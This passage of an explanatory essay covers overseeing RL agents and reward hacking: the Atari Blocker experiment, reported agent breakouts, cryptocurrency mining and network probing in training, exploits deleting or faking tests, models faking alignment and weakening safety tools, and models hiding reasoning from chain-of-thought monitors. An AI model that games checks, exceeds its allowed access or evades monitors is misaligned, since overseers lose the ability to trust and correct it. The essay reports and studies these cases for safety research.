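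The agents learned to play three Atari video games. For about the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then used records of these decisions to train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher. They set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker supervised another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed and was never turned off.

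Dying in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

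Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker did not appear to slow learning in any of them. In Pong, it also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

The death rate in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, but the agent still died 100 times per million frames. In this game, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. An earlier version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this and kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames, but the death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

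Videos showed that the agent had started going to the top right corner of the screen to wait for its enemy. The Blocker had been trained on few examples like this, which is presumably why it failed to react. The agent explored at random, and training reinforced whatever got past the Blocker and scored well. RL was therefore in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, which did not require the agent to have any model of the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

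A comparison agent received the penalties, but nobody blocked its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the supervised agent in Pong tried to enter the forbidden area. Even after mastering the game, it tried about once every 100 games. The probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped the agent's learning, its attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game. They concluded that after the agent had avoided the forbidden area for long enough, further updates made it forget what it had learned, and it had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it.

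Human labour was the other obstacle. The time a person must spend watching is the time needed to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 observations × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. This was feasible because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training an automatic overseer therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. For another game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

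The experiment was also easier than many real tasks in one respect. The researchers chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. With a coding agent, the harmful action may be hard to recognise. Publishing faulty software looks like ordinary work, and the damage may come days later when other people install it.

Research on robots has since moved more of this work to machines. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that earlier systems generally left the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and choose the correction. Its system gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and a human can still take over as a backup.

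Companies that train language models also rely on automatic overseers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's classifiers check model activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, whereas the Blocker intervened before each action took effect. An alert within 30 minutes may come soon enough to stop an intrusion that takes a day, but too late to prevent a file from being deleted.

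A human backstop works only if the person is paying attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* discusses two accidents involving self-driving vehicles, whose makers use data from cars on the road to improve their algorithms, so road users were exposed to a system that was still learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board focused on inadequate safety measures rather than on the software's failures alone, and in one case it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In both accidents, people's lack of engagement with the safety feature mattered more than whether it worked.

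### Simulation and its limits

An agent's mistakes in a simulation don't hurt anyone outside it. The agent could also learn about dangers there and then act more cautiously in the real world. Amodei and colleagues recommend doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but they expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

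People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues point out that people may change strategy in response to an AI system, and they regard predicting such changes as a major unsolved problem. They also consider tasks that involve people the most safety-critical, so simulation is least reliable for the tasks where developers would most like to use it.

Developers of language-model agents use simulations. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained ROME, an agent model. The team built an imitation online shop from real product catalogues, created artificial file and billing systems, and had language models play the users. An agent could place thousands of wrong orders there without charging anybody. But a model playing a customer may not get angry, misunderstand or give up when a real customer would, so an agent can do well in the simulation and still treat real people badly.

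A second weakness is that the simulated world runs on real computers. A simulated helicopter cannot fly out of the simulator and hit a building, but a coding agent runs real commands in a sandbox on a server with real processors and network connections. If the sandbox fails, an attempt meant as practice has effects outside the training run.

### Incidents in training and evaluation

*Let It Flow* reports that during ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared their timing with the training records. The violations coincided with attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code.

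The agent had connected to an outside address without permission and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Some of the flagged traffic also involved attempts to reach internal network resources. None of this was part of the agent's tasks or necessary to complete them. The harm that *Let It Flow* describes fell on Alibaba, which lost computing power it needed for training, paid more to run its servers, and faced legal and reputational risks.

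The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves, so a team that watched only rewards could have missed the problem. The matching times and the records of the agent's commands are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, though weaker evidence of why it did. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to tool use under RL optimisation, but showing that RL made it more common would require comparing the agent with the same model before RL.

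The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during an evaluation, and The Stack describes the agents as "undergoing testing". The breach harmed both OpenAI and a company that had no part in the test.

Evaluations also expose the world to a model's actions, so any estimate of exposure should include their attempts. An evaluation may involve far fewer attempts than training, but each one can be much riskier because testers measuring a dangerous ability try to bring it out. Penalties during earlier training may have shaped what the model tends to do, but once the test is running, protection depends on containing the agents and stopping them quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach.

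In September 2026, an OpenAI model broke out during training and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breakout within 15 minutes, and the company said it had contained the incident. The reported disruption was to OpenAI itself, which halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

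News reports disagree about the date of the incident. A Reuters brief by Singh gives 2 September, which is probably a slip. IT之家, reporting OpenAI's own statement of 18 November, gives 20 September and says that the halt lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also gives 11 days and says that training resumed on 1 October, which is 11 days after 20 September.

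Other cases are harder to classify. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from that summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites and gathering and distributing information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

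*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. This figure cannot be converted into a rate of harm per attempt, because some of those organisations may have suffered no damage and the total number of attempts is not public.

The figure may also be too low, because a company can report only the activity it has found. The Straits Times describes a review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

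## Errors that the grader rewards

Trial-and-error training corrects only the errors that the grader detects. It reinforces any cheating that the grader passes, as when the coding agent in the earlier example deleted its failing tests.

Errors can spread this way without any cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case that OpenAI made public. A grader built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' answers, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins.

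### How a rare exploit becomes common

An exploit is a way to earn reward through a flaw in a task. Suppose a grader runs the model's program with some tests and passes it if the run ends without an error. A program that exits before the tests begin will pass. An attempt may occasionally do this by chance. Most of the other attempts in its group try to solve the problem and fail, so the exploit scores above the group mean and the update makes its steps more likely. Later batches contain more exploits, and training reinforces those too.

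A calculation shows how quickly a model can come to rely on an exploit. Suppose the model either uses the exploit or works honestly, and at first uses the exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The exploit always earns a reward of 1, while honest work passes 25% of the time throughout training. The advantage is the reward minus the mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each update multiplies the probability of each approach by e^(0.2 × its average advantage), then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

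At the first update, the mean reward is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.25, or about 0.251. The exploit's advantage is about +0.749, and the average advantage of honest work is about −0.001. As the exploit spreads, the mean reward rises. This lowers both advantages equally, so the gap between them stays at 0.75. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of using the exploit by e^(0.2 × 0.75), or about 1.16. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an easier task, where honest work passes 90% of the time.

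| Updates | Exploit's share if honest work passes 25% of the time | Exploit's share if honest work passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 40 | 29% | 0.22% |
| 60 | 89% | 0.33% |
| 80 | 99.4% | 0.49% |

The exploit accounts for more than half of attempts after about 46 updates on the hard task and about 345 on the easy one. Exploits therefore spread fastest where the model struggles to do the work properly. The figure of 0.2 is arbitrary and affects only how fast the exploit spreads. The calculation makes early growth look too smooth. With 512 attempts per update, as in R1-Zero's training, an exploit used once in 1,000 attempts would not appear in about 60% of batches, and those batches would not reinforce it.

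Once every attempt uses the exploit, all attempts in a group get the same score and no longer change the model, so training does nothing to remove the exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at the exploits. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the share of attempts that cheated reached about 100% within 24 updates.

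### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

An exploit is a bigger problem if the model also learns other misbehaviour from it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks had made a model misbehave in unrelated ways (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). Broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour is usually called "emergent misalignment", and researchers had already produced it by fine-tuning models on insecure code.

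Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the procedure at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic started with a pretrained model and taught it about the exploits, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented news articles and research papers, or by describing them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. Anthropic then trained the model with RL on coding tasks from its own production training that were open to these exploits. One exploit ended the program early, as in the example above. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests came out true. The third used a settings file to interfere with the testing tool.

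The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should not admit this, then claimed that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

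Anthropic tested several remedies. Preventing the cheating also prevented its side effects, but closing every loophole in every task is difficult. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so a tester who only chatted with it could have missed the problem.

The most successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell sharply. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made that misbehaviour worse. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a forbidden exploit also rewards disobedience, whereas a model that has permission to cheat is following instructions and has less reason to associate the exploit with deceit or sabotage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already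 uses the method when training Claude, in case it fails to detect some exploits.

The researchers designed much of the set-up to produce the effect, choosing tasks with known flaws and telling the model about the exploits in advance. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover the exploits unaided. Giving the model this knowledge is still partly realistic because, as Golechha and colleagues point out, documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's pretraining data and may already have done so. Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment because Anthropic has published neither Claude's parameters nor the training tasks. The study therefore shows that cheating can lead to wider misalignment, but does not estimate how often this happens in normal training.

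### Replications and contrary results

Golechha and colleagues tried the procedure on four open models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The overall score, an average of six tests, reached 12.8% for one version of Olmo-7B trained on synthetic documents. Almost 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which the model acts as a trading assistant and can get its own role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The model framed the colleague in 65% of trials. Its rates on the other tests were 10% or lower.

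These percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original scoring marked gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so they replaced it with a stricter one. For most runs, they also picked the checkpoint just after cheating peaked.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, in a varied set of flawed coding environments without giving them any information about the exploits. Both models found exploits anyway. In one environment, many of the tests could not be overwritten, and the researchers expected GPT-OSS to need real reasoning to get past them. Instead, it learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests for misalignment, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.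 Telling a model during training that reward hacking was "terrible and evil" did not produce wider misalignment either.

Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think RL had taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. They suspect Anthropic's synthetic documents may have mattered because such documents present reward hacking as a single trait, which a model may already associate with malice. They also concede that their training may have been too short or too weak. A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce the effect with RL had failed and gone unpublished. If that is true, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

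Jose and Stastny produced wider misalignment without synthetic documents, using only hints in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Across five runs per condition, inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had not cheated. Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, and their highest misalignment rates on two tests came from models trained with it. Jose and Stastny's evidence is stronger, because Golechha and colleagues made only one run per prompt, on their smallest model.

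Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models without this preparation (0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it.

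Anthropic's follow-up produced a narrower but more dangerous kind of misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

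Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This behavior fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model pursues what it believes its grader rewards, regardless of what its designers intended. The behavior is also compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's results, since their models sought higher scores without showing malice elsewhere. The models differed mainly in how far they would go for a score, which may depend on their ability and how much RL they received.

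Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint supports this but cannot settle it, because long RL training in sound environments might also make a model more persistent. The best comparison would be between Hacker-Opus and a copy of that checkpoint trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

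### What inoculation leaves behind

A remedy can also hide misalignment from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples and applied three remedies, including inoculation prompting. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions, but some of it returned when a question resembled the training material.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. Afterwards, it gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to coding cues after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

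Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, the permission used in training triggered misaligned behavior, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. They used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic uses inoculation in RL. Their closest approximation to RL, fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, left less of this hidden misalignment but did not eliminate it. Developers who use inoculation therefore need to test the finished model with prompts like those used in training.

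### How often current models cheat

Measured rates depend heavily on the test. Impossible tasks make cheating easy to count, because an honest attempt cannot pass. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
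| Impossible coding problems, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer tasks, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer tasks, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating in the newer model but increased it in Opus 4.6 on computer tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a plain prohibition will work.

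Gray Swan, an AI security company, compared how often more recent models cheat in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. The spread suggests that a model can be capable without cheating often. But 25 scenarios cover few of the ways to cheat, so a low rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar tasks.

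Leading models have often cheated on other tests too. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Some cheating also looks like ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models under its usual test conditions and under stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter conditions. Cursor's own model had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks, and the company said the model's score there had reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. Cursor found more cheating in newer models than in older ones, with GPT models a partial exception. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which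 more capable models cheated less, and concludes that the evidence on how cheating varies with capability is mixed.

Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. In a study Rogero cites, Transluce checked real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### Are these ordinary software faults?

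One could see these errors as ordinary faults in training tasks, where somebody wrote a poor test, a model found the gap, and an engineer can close it. Much of the evidence fits this view. Cheating is often easy to see. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, and in one benchmark in Rogero's survey, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Repairs also work. When Jose and Stastny patched the flaws in their environment, the models trained there did not learn to cheat, and inoculation was unnecessary. Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest that even a model that cheats often may pick up few other bad behaviors.

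*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that errors the grader rewards are not only local bugs, partly because large models can reason about how they will be evaluated. The better test of whether they are local bugs is whether a model stops cheating once engineers fix the task on which it learned to cheat.

Models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks often cheat in other situations too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. After this training, GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often, whether or not anyone asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also exploited flaws in new environments, though unevenly, and they often gave up after the first exploit they thought of. Hacker-Opus generalized the most, attacking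 simulated outside companies after being trained on flawed tasks.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest why bad behaviour may spread. They found that a general form of misalignment fitted the training data better than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbances. A model could learn the narrow form only when the researchers penalised changes to its behaviour elsewhere. These results do not show that every exploit will generalise.

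Cheating is also not always visible. If 72% of episodes include an explicit rationale, the other 28% lack one. Penalising what a monitor finds can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, because the patch had not removed whatever tendency training had already reinforced.

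The view that these are ordinary faults is therefore most accurate before a model has learned the exploit. Afterwards, the developer has to fix the model as well as the task, for example by returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread. That checkpoint may be hard to find. In the calculation above, the exploit went from 0.1% of attempts to 99.4% in 80 updates. A developer who saved a checkpoint only every 250 updates, as the K2 Team did in pretraining, could have one checkpoint where the exploit was too rare to notice, followed by one where the model used it almost every time.

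## Retraining a model until it passes its safety tests

After finding that a model is misaligned, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training and test the new model. If that model fails too, the developer can repeat the process until one passes. The passing model may be aligned, or it may be misaligned in a way the tests miss. Which is more likely depends on how many models failed first and how the developer used the test results.

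### The Bumpers loop

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) builds a safety strategy on this process. Developers audit the model with many methods in parallel, such as examining its internal workings or prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant. They repeat the auditing and retraining until no warning signs remain, then release the model in stages and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, they go back to look for a cause.

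Developers might look for a cause by reading the records of RL attempts, testing a series of checkpoints to see when the behaviour began, or running small experiments. The fix can be as simple as changing the reward in one environment or removing a batch of badly labelled data. If runs keep failing in the same way, developers are supposed to change plans and explain as best they can why alignment seems out of reach.

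The strategy rests on the hypothesis that the retraining loop is fairly likely to produce a model that sets off no warnings after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either claim, and it limits the hypothesis to systems about as capable as human experts.

Anthropic considers no audit method reliable enough on its own, but it expects about half a dozen good ones to catch any dangerous model in this range. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal representations that researchers can read. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to do harm from staged ones. If six independent methods each caught only half of all misaligned models, 1 in 64 would escape all six. Real methods probably miss some of the same models, so the true figure would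 be higher.

Anthropic also warns that the loop can undermine the audits. Each round removes misalignment that the audits can detect and leaves any that they can't, so if a model passes only after many rounds, the developer may have selected one that evades them. Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all its proposed methods, a developer could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. It acknowledges that these rough judgements depend partly on how common one believes misalignment to be.

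### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and that an audit catches 90% of those and never fails an aligned model. Of 1,000 runs, 800 produce aligned models, which all pass. The other 200 produce misaligned models, of which 180 fail and 20 pass. A passing model therefore has a 20 in 820 chance of being misaligned, or 2.4%. In general, if m is the share of runs that produce misaligned models and c is the share of those that the audit catches:

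chance that a passing model is misaligned = m(1 − c) ÷ [(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

If the developer discards each failed model and starts an independent run, the figure stays at 2.4% however many runs fail first. Each new run has the same 20% chance of producing a misaligned model, and the audit is just as likely to catch it. The other rows of the table cover cases where misalignment is more common or the audit is weaker.

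| Runs that produce a misaligned model | Misaligned models the audit catches | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |

A developer doesn't know the true share of misaligned runs, but a long series of failed audits suggests it is high. If the share were 20%, only 18% of runs would fail the audit, and five failures in a row would happen about once in 5,300 tries. If it were 90%, 81% of runs would fail, and five in a row would happen 35% of the time.

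Suppose the developer begins 90% sure that the share is 20% and gives a 10% chance to its being 90%. Each failure makes the higher share more likely, so a later pass is worth less:

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 46% |

The audit is equally good in every row. The failures only mean that the developer's training methods are probably worse than expected. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about supposedly independent attempts. The same community of researchers comes up with all the training methods, and successive runs may differ in only a few settings, so if one method fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

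Retraining can also weaken the audit. Suppose engineers read the transcripts of failed audits and adjust the training until those answers disappear. The new model may still be misaligned but give acceptable answers to similar questions. If the audit then catches 50% of misaligned models instead of 90%, the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises from 2.4% to 11%, even though misalignment is no more common than before. The drop to 50% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly repeated use makes a real audit less effective.

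False alarms barely change the result of the first calculation. If the audit also failed 10% of aligned models, a passing model would have a 2.7% chance of being misaligned. However, 26% of runs would fail instead of 18%, and each extra failure would give the developer another reason to adapt the training to the audit. Anthropic expects many warning signs to be ambiguous, so developers will sometimes retrain a model to fix a problem it doesn't have.

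### Training on a test or rejecting models with it

A developer can use a test during training, penalising the model whenever it fails, or use it only to accept or reject the finished model. Matt MacDermott compares the two in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). In his example, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned models pass it 10% of the time, but a small change in parameters is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes.

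If the developer penalizes a model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects a passing model to have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. Training would probably make the small change needed to pass and leave the misalignment in place. If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, the chance is 50%, because out of 1,000 runs, 90 would produce aligned models that pass and 90 would produce misaligned models that pass. The developer would need between five and six runs on average to get a pass.

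MacDermott compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a phrase and soon finds somebody who knows French. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

The Bumpers loop falls between these two cases. Engineers use the audit results to decide what to change, so the next run is not an independent draw, but the results do not directly change the model's parameters. MacDermott recognises that developers normally use test scores to choose what to try next, but considers this much closer to random retries than to direct training on the test. He notes that in ordinary machine learning it causes far less overfitting than direct training does. Developers could keep the runs more independent by telling the training team only whether a model passed, but the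 team would then have less information for finding the cause of a failure.

Saving a test for the end is not always the better choice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that training on a test can also make more of the models aligned. The outcome follows from a form of Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

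In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models 10%, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 60% but caused every model to pass, the test would no longer help tell them apart, but a passing model's chance of being aligned would rise to 60%. MacDermott expects such gains to be more likely early in training, when a model is less able to fake a pass and its values may still be easy to change.

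Cost also matters. In the post's hypothetical example, each run costs $10 billion, and an organisation might discard several before abandoning the approach. The post recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work, then dropping the ones that don't. That should raise the share of models that are aligned, whereas only rejecting failures leaves it unchanged.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* calculates how much improvement would justify training on a test. Scheming here means pursuing unintended goals while hiding them, and a monitor is a system that looks for signs of it. A training run can produce an aligned model, with probability A; a schemer the monitor can detect, with probability W; or a schemer it can't detect, with probability S. Training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers, and their probability shifts to the other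 two groups.

Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. If R is 1, training favours neither group. The probability of an undetectable schemer after training is S ÷ (R × A + S), which is no higher than before only if:

R ≥ 1 + W ÷ A

In the post's example, 60% of checkpoints are detectable schemers, 30% are aligned and 10% are undetectable schemers. If R is 1, training raises the share of aligned models to 75% but also raises the share of undetectable schemers to 25%. R would have to be 3 to keep that share at 10%. In the 20% example above, where 80% are aligned, 18% are detectable schemers and 2% are undetectable schemers, an R of about 1.2 would keep the undetectable share from rising. If 90% of runs were misaligned, R would have to be 9.1. A developer should be more cautious about training against the monitor the more often it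 finds scheming across different checkpoints.

This is a strict standard because it counts only undetectable schemers. In the post's example, total misalignment falls from 70% to 25% even when R is 1. A developer who has to use the model immediately might reasonably accept that trade. A commenter on the post adds that discarding a run and starting again independently has the same effect as an R of exactly 1.

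In practice, nobody knows how to measure R reliably. The post suggests training against some monitors and checking the result with others, but that requires several monitors that don't fail in the same way. One commenter doubted that enough of these exist and objected that training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement. Another thought that training on detected examples was reasonable for frequent failures that each do little harm, since developers learn little from seeing the same failure again.

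### Penalising bad reasoning

The danger of training on a monitor is easiest to see with written reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating or deceit. Penalising the model for what the monitor finds may make the model behave better, or may only stop it from writing those signs down.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and used a monitor to penalise reasoning that revealed reward hacking. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning, so the monitor stopped detecting the cheating.

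The experiment made concealment relatively easy. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. The 2026 post cites a commenter, Josh Levy, who argued that if the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places. The study therefore shows that penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to conceal its cheating, but not that every monitor would have this effect.

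OpenAI adopted a policy of not grading reasoning during RL, then found that it had accidentally broken the policy. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system had detected the error. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

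OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to an outside reviewer, who mostly agreed with it in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's main evidence was that the graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and that a general measure of how well the reasoning exposed misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

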